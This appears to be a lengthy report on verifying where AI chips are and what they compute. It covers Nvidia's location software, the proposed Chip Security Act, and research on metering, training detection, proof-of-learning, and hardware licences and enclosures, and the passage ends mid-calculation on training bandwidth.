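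### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already has software that can report where its chips are. It presented the service, now called Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 as an optional tool for managing data centres. Nvidia said at the time that its chips had no hardware tracking technology, kill switches or backdoors.

The customer installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends Nvidia's cloud service data on the chips' power use, temperature, workload, memory errors and links to other chips, and an inventory of the hardware and its software versions. Nvidia says that the agent collects only machine data and can't change a server's settings, and that its code is public so customers can check this. Tom's Hardware reports that the service estimates location partly from network delays, and Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that it can identify the country a chip is in.

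The service can also check a chip's identity and firmware once a day through attestation, in which the chip produces a cryptographically signed statement. Attestation works only on Blackwell chips and the newer Vera Rubin generation. Nvidia's *RPM Installation* guide confirms that Hopper chips, which include the H100, H200 and H20, run without it. A later version of the service added support for the older A100 and some data-centre chips of the RTX 4090's generation, but attestation still required Blackwell or Vera Rubin chips.

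The gap matters because smugglers have moved many older chips, with Hoppers making up about 83% of smuggled chips in 2024, Epoch AI estimates. For Hoppers, Nvidia depends on software running on a server the customer controls. Nvidia can also issue a digitally signed inventory report. The signature shows that Nvidia produced the report, but it doesn't make the customer's data more reliable.

In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia was requiring Southeast Asian cloud companies to join Fleet Intelligence to get official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips. On 30 November, Nvidia announced a wider expansion of its export compliance programmes, under which it will require all "neoclouds" (newer cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use the software. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*,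 reports that Nvidia will also continue checking customers' sites after delivery.

The software then covered more than 100,000 chips, roughly 1% of the AI chips Nvidia had shipped by late 2025. The new requirement will raise the share, but it doesn't apply to universities, resellers or companies that run their own data centres. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traced smuggling routes, found that restricted chips were reaching China through university purchases as well as Southeast Asia.

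Nvidia also has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what penalties it will impose on cloud companies that refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Its strongest sanction would be to stop supplying them, since its Fleet Intelligence software only monitors chips. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs* explains that Nvidia can't use the software to switch off a chip, even if it finds that the chip is in China.

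International Computer Concepts, an American supplier with customers in Malaysia, told Martin that it would adopt the tool if doing so helped it get export approval. The prospect of approval may be a more effective incentive than a penalty, at least for honest companies.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may soon require some form of location check. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. His version would require advanced chips to have security mechanisms before export and exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed its version in March 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

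The most detailed recent text is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which Representative Bill Huizenga offered to the House defence bill in June. It would require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered data-centre chip that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. Despite the name, the mechanism doesn't have to be in the chip. The Commerce Department could accept:

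- periodic on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination
- periodic confirmations that all the chips are accounted for, from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another reliable body that keeps secure control of them
- pings to a trusted landmark server, using software or firmware
- any other method that shows with significant confidence that the chip hasn't gone to a prohibited country

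The department could set different requirements for different regions and companies. For example, a large American cloud company might only have to confirm its inventory, while a new company in a country with a smuggling problem might also need pings.

The amendment gives the department these deadlines, counted from the day the Act becomes law:

| Time after enactment | What the Commerce Department must or may do |
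|---|---|
| 210 days | Report to Congress on which mechanisms it plans to use |
| 270 days | Publish proposed rules |
| 1 year | Publish the final rule and require the mechanisms |
| 2 years | Finish its first review of stronger mechanisms |
| Up to 4 years | Require any stronger mechanisms from that review |

If the Act became law in December 2026, companies might not have to comply until December 2027. The amendment would cover chips already in data centres abroad only if someone re-exported or transferred them, so it would do little to help find the hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents that Epoch AI believes are already in China.

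The department may record every covered chip's location and current user, which would amount to a registry of exported chips, and may require anyone in the supply chain to supply the information. The final rule may also require companies to report when a mechanism can't confirm a chip's location, after allowing them time for repairs. The 2025 bill made reporting evidence of diversion compulsory, so the June text gives the department more discretion.

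The amendment states that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch, a location-based lock or any other feature that could hinder how a chip works, or to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. This is slightly weaker than a ban on such requirements, because the amendment leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact. It exempts gaming cards, central processors, network switches and all chips inside the United States. The department could waive the requirements if they put American companies at an undue disadvantage and other export powers had failed to deal with foreign competition, but it would have to give Congress a quantitative case 30 days beforehand.

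In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises the bill for allowing "periodic" inspections rather than requiring random or short-notice ones. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the objection is sound. Dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case would be hard to have ready for an unexpected visit. The Commerce Department could fix this in its final rule without changing the bill. Rehman also argues that the deadlines are too long. The deadlines are maximums, so the department could move faster, but public consultation and setting up landmarks are reasons to use the time.

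In early December 2026, the Chip Security Act, like the AI OVERWATCH Act, was waiting for the annual defence bill to pass. On 3 December, Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to include both in the bill, Eastland reports. The final wording could still differ from Huizenga's amendment.

### Objections from industry and supporters' replies

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and cosponsor, says that in private technical discussions Nvidia's representatives reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this". His account comes from an interview with *MIT Technology Review*, summarised in Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite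 Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked about Foster's account.

Nvidia's announcement two weeks later matters more than the private conversation. By requiring foreign cloud companies to use location software, Nvidia all but conceded that tracking is feasible when customers cooperate. It is still fair to call the software "untested" against a well-funded smuggler.

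Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that real-time tracking is not feasible at scale and that location reveals little without context. A chip in Singapore might serve an American company's customers or train a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The second point is right, because a location check can't show who is using a chip remotely. But the bill doesn't require real-time tracking, and a check every few weeks could still catch chips that have left the country. Officials need other rules for remote users and for chips that never leave the United States.

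Opponents also worry about surveillance and security. Some compare the proposal to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s encryption device with a built-in way for the US government to read users' messages. The CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies that location verification doesn't decrypt anything. This is a good answer for pings, since a chip can sign a random number without revealing the customer's data or model. But monitoring software that reports temperature, workload and errors reveals more, and any program with access to every server in a data centre gives attackers another target.

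The CAIS Action Fund is less convincing on government access. It says location data would stay with companies unless they found credible evidence of diversion or tampering, but Huizenga's amendment lets the Commerce Department keep its own record of where each exported chip is and who uses it. Even if that record isn't a live feed, customers could reasonably see it as government monitoring.

Location checks are a commercial problem if foreign buyers distrust them, even if the technology is harmless. In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over claims that the H20 had location tracking and a remote shutdown feature (Schneier 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denies building such features into its hardware. If Congress requires location checks, rivals such as Huawei can tell buyers that American chips report to Washington.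 The effect on sales is hard to predict. Buyers in Malaysia or the Gulf may accept a check if it gets them a licence sooner, and Huizenga's amendment calls for the Commerce Department to consider looser export rules for chips with location checks.

Foster says the reports about Huang and Megaspeed have increased support for the bill among his colleagues. According to Infobae, he plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require an advanced chip to verify a licence before it could connect.

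## Measuring and proving what a chip has computed

A location check can show that a chip is in Malaysia, but not whether it is answering customers' questions or training a model above a legal threshold. To find that out, regulators still rely on the developer's own records. Researchers have proposed several ways to get evidence from the hardware instead. Some of the components these methods need already ship in commercial chips, but nobody has yet combined them into a system that works even when the chip's owner tries to cheat.

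### Attestation

A verifier first needs to know which chip it is dealing with and what software controls it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes how attestation establishes both. Attestation, like location pings, uses a secret key stored in each chip. According to Ansari, Nvidia fuses the keys into the H100 at the factory.

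When the chip starts, it computes a hash of its firmware, the low-level software that runs it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if one bit of the firmware changes. As in a ping, the verifier sends a new random number, but the chip signs the hash along with the number. The verifier then checks the signature and compares the hash with a list of approved firmware.

A valid report is good evidence that a genuine chip loaded approved firmware. It doesn't identify the job, since the same firmware can be used for weather simulation or AI training. The chip can add other measurements to the report, such as a count of operations, but signing a wrong figure doesn't make it accurate, as with Nvidia's signed inventory reports.

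Companies already use these methods. Google checks remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centres, according to *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). Google owns those chips and wants the check to work, but a regulator has to allow for owners who want it to fail. CNAS warns that makers of commercial security features don't usually design them to resist a well-resourced attacker who has physical access to the hardware.

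### Counting operations

Compute metering could start from counters that chips already have. The H100 counts its floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, and traffic over NVLink and PCI Express. Engineers use these counters to find out why a program is slow, so it makes sense that they can reset them, but this also makes the counters poor evidence. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) points out that whoever controls the server can reset, forge or suppress the readings, and that the H100 has no sealed log to compare them with.

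O'Gara and colleagues propose secure meters that the user can't reset. The running total would have to only increase and survive a loss of power. Surviving a power loss is difficult because the flash memory that keeps data without power is too slow to update after every operation and wears out with use. If the chip saved its total only once an hour, an owner could cut the power just before each save and hide almost an hour of work each time. To prevent this, a capacitor could hold enough charge for a final save, or the chip could round its total up every time it restarts.

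Ansari says on-chip metering still needs research, citing an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. Adapting the existing counters would be the cheapest option but also the easiest to cheat. Stronger designs would add a separate "guarantee processor" to monitor the chip.

An inspector can learn little about a training run from one chip's count. At 400 trillion useful operations per second, an H100 would need about 790 years to reach the European threshold of 10^25 operations. In a cluster like Meta's, the average chip has done only about 6 × 10^20 operations when the run reaches that threshold. An inspector would have to add up the counts from all 16,384 chips, plus any that failed and were replaced. If a run took 1.5 × 10^25 operations and the owner reported only 10,000 of the chips,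 the reported total would be 9.2 × 10^24, just under the threshold.

The inspector therefore also needs to know which chips worked together. Management software can show how a cluster is connected, but the owner runs that software, and a network card or switch detects only the devices attached to it. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that chips could check each other's cryptographic identities before exchanging data. They expect decentralised training to make this harder, because it is hard to tell where the effective cluster ends.

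Even a complete and honestly reported total may not match the developer's figure. Chips often discard intermediate results during training to save memory, then calculate them again for the backward pass. If a chip repeats the whole forward pass, it does about eight operations per parameter and token instead of the six in the 6ND formula. With that repetition, the counters would show about 1.07 × 10^25 FLOP for a model that took 8 × 10^24 by the formula. They would also include abandoned runs, tests and any work for customers.

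Monfared and colleagues explore how a verifier could work without trusting the server or the chip. The verifier sets the chip a puzzle, such as multiplying two large random matrices, and times the answer. A late answer suggests that the chip is busy with something else, or that the owner passed the puzzle to another machine.

The verifier can check the answer with little computation. To test whether A × B = C, it can pick a random column of numbers r and check whether A × (B × r) equals C × r. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, this takes about 300 million multiply-adds, while the chip has to do a trillion. The method shows how much capacity is free at that moment, but not what the rest is doing. It also uses power and chip time, and the researchers describe the results as indicators of use rather than proof.

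### Accounting for the time of every chip

A developer might report one training run accurately and hide another. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, propose comparing the work a developer has declared with the total its chips could have done. One version of the test is:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

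Suppose a developer runs 16,000 H100s for 90 days, or 34.6 million chip-hours, and declares a training run the size of Llama 3.1 405B's. At 40% utilisation, that training run would use about 26 million of those chip-hours. The other 8 million would be enough for a second run of about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the European threshold.

The weak point is utilisation. If the developer said that its software reached only 31%, the declared run would explain nearly all the hours. This claim would be hard to disprove, because utilisation can vary from below 1% to around 90% depending on the job, the hardware and the code. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors assume the declared work ran efficiently. This would make a run harder to hide, but it would also put an honest developer with slow code under suspicion. Even Meta's reported range of 38% to 43% leaves more than 3 million chip-hours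 in doubt.

Inspectors could narrow the gap with power meters and other sensors outside the chips. These can be added to hardware already in use, and inspectors can choose a supplier they trust. But power use indicates the number of operations only imprecisely, so Baker and colleagues think the approach suits rules under which a small amount of undeclared computing is tolerable. A developer could also declare useless work to account for the missing hours. Inspectors would then have to find code whose results nobody uses, and the researchers expect this to be one of the harder problems.

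### Recognising a training run from its signals

Workload classification is a simpler task: determining whether a chip is training a model at all. Training tends to keep chips busy in a repeating pattern, with bursts of network traffic when the chips combine their corrections to the model. Ansari reports that classifiers developed on data such as the MIT Supercloud Dataset, a set of records from an MIT computing cluster, identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, though none of the users was trying to hide anything. The classifiers used power consumption, network traffic, processor use and memory bandwidth.

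In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) read nine signals from Nvidia chips once a second: processor and memory utilisation, memory used, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and data sent and received over PCI Express. None of these exposes the model or its data, and reading them doesn't noticeably slow the job.

The data came from 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, from a laptop GPU to the B200. The runs included ordinary training, disguised training, inference (running finished models to answer requests), and other jobs such as scientific simulation and cryptocurrency mining. The researchers cut the readings into 30-second windows and calculated 166 features of each, such as how much the power varied and whether it rose and fell regularly. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, correctly classified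 windows as training or not 98.2% of the time.

The researchers needed patterns over time to distinguish training from other jobs. In a separate test, they looked only at how much arithmetic a job did for each byte it moved from memory, and 101 of 286 jobs that weren't training fell within the range typical of training.

They then spent five rounds inventing disguises and retraining the classifier to detect them. The last column of the table is the best guide to how well the classifier would detect a disguise the regulator hasn't seen before, because those results come from a classifier trained on other disguises but not on the one being tested.

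| Round | How the evader disguised training | Detected before retraining | Detected when new to the retrained classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Varying how hard the chip worked | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Using less memory or imitating other jobs | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Mixing training with inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | Combining several disguises | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | Spreading the work between chips | 71–100% | 100% |
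| 5 | Exploiting knowledge of the classifier's inner workings | 6–100% | 43–87% |

Once the classifier had trained on a disguise, it caught every instance of it. The 43% figure is for a case in which an evader who had studied the previous classifier hid LoRA fine-tuning among a lot of inference. LoRA is a light form of fine-tuning that adjusts only a small set of added parameters. A large pre-training run would be much harder to hide this way.

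Rahman and Tajdari conclude that defenders have a structural advantage because training uses so much energy. For each token, the forward and backward passes together take about three times as much computation as inference. An evader can hide training by mixing it with other work, but that wastes capacity. With 20 batches of inference for every equal-sized batch of training, only 3/23 of the computation would go to training, so the run would need nearly eight times as many chip-hours. That would be prohibitively expensive for a developer who had to run inference solely as cover. It might cost much less for one with millions of real customers, whose requests it has to process anyway.

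The experiments also used no more than eight chips in one server, and the evaders used standard software rather than writing their own low-level code. Most importantly, the results assume that nobody has tampered with the readings. Cloud customers usually can't alter them, so providers may be able to use a classifier on customers sooner than governments can use one on a data centre's owner. The researchers say that monitoring an owner would require chips with tamper-resistant readings, signed reports and attested monitoring software. A separate power meter would also help, because some disguises in their desktop tests kept the main processor so busy that power use outside the graphics chip rose to 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts for ordinary jobs.

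### False alarms across many jobs

The classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly labelled 3.06% of non-training activity as training. These results look good partly because more than 60% of the test runs were training, whereas most alarms would be false in a data centre where training is rare.

Take 100,000 jobs, and treat the error rates as applying to whole jobs:

| | 1,000 jobs are training | 10 jobs are training |
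|---|---|---|
| Training jobs flagged | 989 | about 10 |
| Other jobs flagged | 3,029 | 3,060 |
| Share of flagged jobs that are training | 25% | 0.3% |

Inspectors could demand stronger evidence before they flag a job, but they would then miss more training jobs. Watching each job for longer has limited benefit, because an inference job that resembles training for 30 seconds may well resemble it all day.

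A better remedy is to look only at big jobs. If a provider had 200 jobs that each used more than 1,000 chips for a month, a 3% error rate would produce at most six false alarms, and staff could investigate each one. Most training is also legal, and Baker and colleagues consider classification too coarse to enforce rules about particular kinds of training, because it can't reveal which model a developer is training or on what data.

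### Re-running parts of a training record

To learn that, inspectors need a record of the run and a way to check it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, set out the most influential scheme. It builds on proof-of-learning, a method for showing that someone really trained a model by re-running parts of the process. It works as follows:

1. At random moments, firmware briefly pauses a chip, copies the model parameters in its memory and stores a hash of them. The owner keeps the copy. The timing has to be random, or the owner could swap in harmless parameters just before each snapshot.
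2. The developer keeps a transcript of the run, with the training data in order, the settings, and full copies of the model (checkpoints) from along the way.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the stored hashes, and ask for the transcript behind each one.
4. They pick some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, start from the earlier one, and repeat the training between the two. The result should be very close to the later checkpoint. It won't be identical, because small variations in the hardware's arithmetic build up.

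The developer wouldn't have to hand over its model or data. It would give the inspectors only hashes at first, and the re-run would take place on a "trusted cluster", a set of chips that both sides trust and that has no outside connection.

Random sampling keeps the number of inspections manageable. Suppose inspectors want to detect runs of about 10^25 FLOP by an owner with 100,000 H100s. At peak speed, such a run would occupy about 3,800 of the chips for 30 days, or 3.8% of them. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, the chance that it has taken at least one in that time is

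1 − e^(−30 ÷ 10) ≈ 95%

A randomly chosen chip therefore has a 3.6% chance of holding evidence of the run. To have a 90% chance of finding at least one, the inspectors need n chips, where

1 − (1 − 0.036)^n = 0.9, so n ≈ 63

That is 63 chips a month. The guarantee covers only runs at least twice the size of the limit, because a snapshot taken before a run passes the limit doesn't prove a violation. A real run at 40% utilisation would occupy more chips and be easier to catch.

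Shavit estimated that about 232 inspectors could cover 10 million chips worldwide, assuming each chip was three times as fast as an H100. For comparison, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. But the number of inspections grows roughly in proportion to the number of chips, and the largest designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips by late 2025.

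The overhead looks tolerable. If each chip in a cluster of 16,384 took a snapshot every ten days, a chip somewhere in the cluster would pause every 53 seconds. If all the other chips had to wait a full second each time, the run would take about 2% longer. Re-running 1% of Llama 3.1 405B's training would take a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s about 11 days. Storage is a bigger problem, since each checkpoint of a large model can take up terabytes.

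Forged transcripts are the most serious problem. If a developer divides its transcript into 1,000 segments and fakes only one, inspectors who re-run ten at random have a 1% chance of choosing it. The original proof-of-learning proposal included a rule for picking the segments most worth checking, but other researchers then built fake transcripts that passed. The problem is harder still in Shavit's version, where a dishonest developer knows the model's true history and may be willing to spend as much on forging a false one as it spent on training.

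Shavit suggests several defences. Inspectors could require every run to start from random numbers generated in a known way, so that a developer couldn't present one long run as several short ones. They could keep some of their tests secret. They could also make the developer commit to its data and settings before training by storing a hash of them on the chip. At that point the developer can't know what the snapshots will contain, so it can't invent a history to fit them. Committing to the data in advance is much harder with reinforcement learning, which developers now rely on heavily, because the model generates its own training data as it goes.

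Baker and colleagues later pointed out that a developer could submit "training" code that copies in parameters prepared beforehand, so inspectors would have to check that the code learns from its data. They suggest enforcing a fixed structure on the code, but accept that nobody has shown these checks to be secure against new attacks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimated that chips able to log their own parameters were one to five years away.

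Some newer work comes from people who buy and sell training. *OVIG* (2026) proposes a system in which a customer specifies a training job and a provider carries it out, then commits to a record of the run. After that, a random draw decides which parts a committee will re-run, and the provider gets paid only if they all pass. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) has the trainer commit to the data and the process in advance, because trainers might otherwise log only part of a run or pick the checkpoints that suit them. These designs are useful for governments, but they address dishonest providers who want payment for work they didn't do, whereas a dishonest developer wants to conceal work it did. A perfect record of one run is no evidence that there wasn't another, so governments would still need to account for the rest of the chips' time.

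Cryptography might eventually let verifiers check training without re-running any of it. With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer could convince a verifier that it followed a certain training process without revealing the model or the data. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes early prototypes but finds training much harder to prove than inference, because training runs for so long and involves randomness, and each step depends on the one before. Researchers are still measuring which parts of training make the proofs require so much computation.

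### Tamper-proof and tamper-evident hardware

All of these methods except outside sensors and timed puzzles depend on the chip reporting accurately while it is in its owner's possession. Researchers with physical access to the hardware have broken protected computing environments, and Monfared and colleagues note that Nvidia treats advanced physical attacks as outside the scope of its protections.

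O'Gara and colleagues call hardware tamper-proof if no relevant attacker has the skill and money to alter it. Tamper-evident hardware works like the seal on a medicine bottle. It lets an inspector tell quickly and cheaply that an attack has happened, though it doesn't stop the attack.

Tamper evidence may be enough where inspectors can visit. In the example with 100,000 chips, an owner who wanted to hide the run would have to tamper with all 3,800 chips involved, because any untouched one might hold a snapshot. Inspectors who picked 60 chips at random would have a 90% chance of finding at least one altered chip. Tampering therefore wouldn't improve the owner's odds of hiding the run, as long as inspectors could recognise it. Shavit expects they usually could, since most physical attacks damage the chip.

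Ansari argues for this standard on similar grounds. A government with a specialised laboratory could probably defeat the protection on one chip, but defeating it on thousands would be extremely expensive, and nuclear inspectors already look for signs of interference. Tamper-evident hardware is also less disruptive than an enclosure that wipes its keys when it detects an intrusion. If each enclosure gave a false alarm once in a thousand years, a cluster of 16,384 chips would still lose a chip about every three weeks.

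The argument fails where inspectors can't go, as with chips smuggled into China, or where the owner doesn't mind being caught. A chip with a stolen key could also send false reports until someone inspected it. And modern chips are so dense that small changes are getting harder to find.

A backdoor added during design or manufacture would be worse, because it would be in every chip and inspectors would have no clean chip for comparison. Open designs for the security circuits would help, because outside experts could examine them for flaws. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Microsoft have agreed to use one such design, called Caliptra, according to Shavit. Experts would still have to confirm that the factory followed the design, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved problem.

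## Licences and limits built into chips

A meter or an attestation report gives a regulator evidence but doesn't stop the chip from running. Some researchers have designed controls that restrict the chip itself, so that it runs only with permission or can connect to only a few other chips. These controls are still mostly designs, though chipmakers have sold chips with milder restrictions for commercial reasons.

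### The offline licence

An offline licence lets a chip run only while it has a signed permission for a set amount of work. The chip stops when the permission runs out, so an owner who wants to misuse it can't keep it running by blocking a stop signal, as they could with an ordinary off-switch. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, call offline licensing the only reliable way to build a remote off-switch.

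Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, set out a simple version that a chipmaker could deliver as a firmware update. A regulator decides who gets licences, because a chipmaker would have a conflict of interest. The owner sends in the chips' identity numbers, by email if necessary, and gets back a small file for each chip. The file names the chip, carries a licence number and gives an allowance in clock cycles, and the regulator signs it with a secret key. The rest happens on the chip:

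1. The chip starts up, confirms that its firmware is genuine, and looks for a stored licence.
2. It checks the regulator's signature and the chip's name. The licence number must also be higher than any the chip has used before, so the owner can't use a licence twice.
3. It records the licence number in memory that the owner can't alter, and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip's clock ticks.
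5. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it reports an error and does no more computing until the owner loads one.

Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 clock cycles. An H100 runs at about 1.8 billion cycles per second, so the licence would last:

10^15 ÷ (1.8 × 10^9) ≈ 560,000 seconds ≈ 6.4 days

A cluster like Meta's takes 18 days to reach the European threshold, so each chip would need three of these licences. A worried regulator could refuse the third. If each licence lasted three months, the run would be over before the regulator could refuse a new one. Owners could also save up licences, so Petrie suggests that, before issuing more, regulators ask for an attestation that a chip has used its old ones.

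Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can count them and they closely track how long a chip has been in use. But the count doesn't show whether a chip is training AI or simulating weather, so the regulator has to judge the customer rather than the computation. This works better for export control than for a compute threshold. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) also want tamper-proof caps on the number of operations. A single chip can't enforce such a cap because it counts only a tiny part of a large run's total.

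A firmware licence is quick to build because it uses protections that chips already have. Nvidia's documentation suggests that the H100 has all the essential ones, including a block on loading old firmware. But storage may limit the number of licences each chip can use. Petrie guesses that the H100's most secure memory, a set of fuses that can each change only once, may have tens or hundreds of bits free. With 100 free bits and one bit per licence, six-day licences would run out in under two years. To cover five years, each licence would have to last about 18 days.

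Petrie expects physical attacks on the firmware to need expensive equipment and to be hard to repeat across thousands of chips. A software flaw is more dangerous because, if the chipmaker signed and released one flawed version, owners who never updated past it could exploit the flaw indefinitely.

The licence would also do little about chips that have already been smuggled, because someone has to install the firmware update. The US government could make installing it a condition of future purchases, but a smuggler with a large stock of H100s would ignore that. Manufacturers could install the firmware on new chips at the factory. A smuggled chip would then stop working when its allowance ran out, unless someone lied to the regulator to renew it.

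Companies already sell similar licences. O'Gara and colleagues point out that Intel's On Demand service, for example, requires customers to buy a licence to unlock certain chip functions.

### Security blocks inside the chip

Anyone who bypasses a firmware licence can use the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of locks, called "security blocks", into the silicon. Each block controls a small but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, and has its own usage allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip powers on. To refill the allowance, the block generates a random number, the owner sends it to the regulator, and the regulator returns a licence that works only for that number. If the allowance runs out, that part of the chip stops and the overall calculation goes wrong. An attacker would have to disable most of the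 blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

The blocks take up very little room. The circuit that checks signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, and Petrie allows 40,000 transistors for a whole block. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use:

10,000 × 40,000 ÷ (80 × 10^9) = 0.5%

The bigger difficulties are in design and administration. Engineers would have to fit the blocks into a crowded layout, and a faulty block could interrupt legitimate work. The regulator would also have to provide a separate signature for each block. For 16,384 chips with 10,000 blocks each, every renewal would require about 164 million signatures, and Petrie assumes two renewals a day. Computers can produce signatures at that rate, but the signing key would be in constant use and couldn't be kept offline. Each chip would also send out about 160 kilobytes of random numbers per renewal.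 Petrie acknowledges that outgoing data may worry operators who keep their data centres disconnected for security.

In the main design, the security block stores only the regulator's public key, so an owner who took the chip apart would find no secret to steal. This is a clear advantage over location pings, which depend on a secret key inside the chip.

But 10,000 copies of one block design share the same flaws, and a thief with the regulator's secret key could unlock all of them. Petrie would therefore require several parties to sign each licence, use different keys for different batches of chips, and put several kinds of block on each chip. One kind uses no cryptography. Instead, the block and the regulator share 10,000 secret bits, and each licence must contain 50 of them, chosen at random. After five years and about 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the secret bits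 and would have to guess about 25 bits of the next licence. Trying all 2^25 possibilities at one guess per second would take about a year.

### A guarantee processor in a sealed box

FlexHEG, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, puts the controls next to the AI chip instead of building them throughout the chip itself. All data and instructions entering or leaving the chip pass through a small guarantee processor, which can encrypt, record or block them. A sealed enclosure surrounds both the chip and the processor. If someone breaks the seal, sensors trigger a circuit that wipes the secret keys and, in the strictest version, permanently disables the chip.

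This design can enforce a rule about a whole training run. Each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to its chip's results, recording how many operations produced them. The next processor adds its own chip's work and passes the total on. The processors could then stop a run at 10^25 FLOP, or the developer could prove that it stayed below that figure without revealing the exact total. The receipts have to be detailed enough that the processors don't count the same work twice.

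Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, don't estimate a price. They guess that an added cost of 1–2% would be tolerable in ordinary conditions, and 5% if regulations required it. On a $26,000 H100, that would leave $260 to $1,300 for the processor, the enclosure and the sensors. They do estimate the work of encryption, at about 75 operations per byte. If an H100 encrypted all its NVLink traffic itself, this would take up:

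900 × 10^9 × 75 ÷ (1.98 × 10^15) ≈ 3% of its 8-bit speed

Encrypting all traffic between the chip and its memory would take about 11%, which is a good reason to put the memory inside the enclosure. Dedicated circuits could do the encryption more efficiently. Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much routing all the chip's traffic through another processor would slow it down.

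Heat and repairs may cause more trouble than encryption when chips are sealed in an enclosure. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure has to release while keeping tools out. Technicians also shouldn't open the enclosure to replace a failed part. A larger enclosure is easier to fit to existing servers, but it is more likely to have a part fail inside, and an attacker who opens it gets access to every chip it holds. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat the best enclosures available today, though the cost per device is hard to estimate.

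| | Firmware licence | Security blocks | FlexHEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips already sold | Yes, if the owner installs it | No | Possibly, with added parts |
| Limit on a whole training run | No | Not in the basic design | Yes, in principle |
| Main burden | Issuing licences | Redesigning the chip | Enclosure, cooling and repairs |
| Main weakness | One firmware flaw can free many chips | A shared design flaw | One breach exposes everything in the box |

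All three depend on the signing keys staying secure. FlexHEG can monitor the most, but it can't detect a customer's intent, because a model searching for security flaws does the same computation whether its user wants to repair them or exploit them. FlexHEG also can't keep monitoring a model if the rules allow its parameters to leave unencrypted.

### Caps on links between chips

A regulator could instead leave every chip running and limit how many can work together. O'Gara and colleagues describe two ways to do this. In a "fixed set", the manufacturer assembles chips into a pod, and each chip can connect at high speed only to others in its pod. With an "adjustable cap", a chip checks the cryptographic identity of other chips and connects to no more than a permitted number, which only a regulator or another trusted body can raise. Encryption could enforce either limit, since a chip without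 the right key couldn't read what the others sent.

Link caps would let foreign customers run models and do small jobs on chips that the US government doesn't want in a large training cluster. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for proposals for hardware that could limit the training of large models, and said it could exempt such chips from some controls, according to CNAS.

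Chips in large clusters fail often, so a pod sealed to a fixed set of chips would need a secure way to accept replacements. Link caps are also easier to defeat in bulk than licences. An owner who wants to run 1,000 chips without licences has to defeat the control on every chip, but may be able to join two pods by tampering with only the few devices that carry corrections between them.

Low-communication training may not require any tampering. In Meta's arrangement, one copy of Llama 3.1 405B took up 128 chips and finished a step about every six seconds. At two bytes per parameter, a full set of corrections is 810 gigabytes. The connection each copy needs depends on how often it sends them:

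- after every step: 810 GB ÷ 6 seconds = 135 GB per second
- after every 500 steps: 810 GB ÷ 3,000 seconds = 0.27 GB per second

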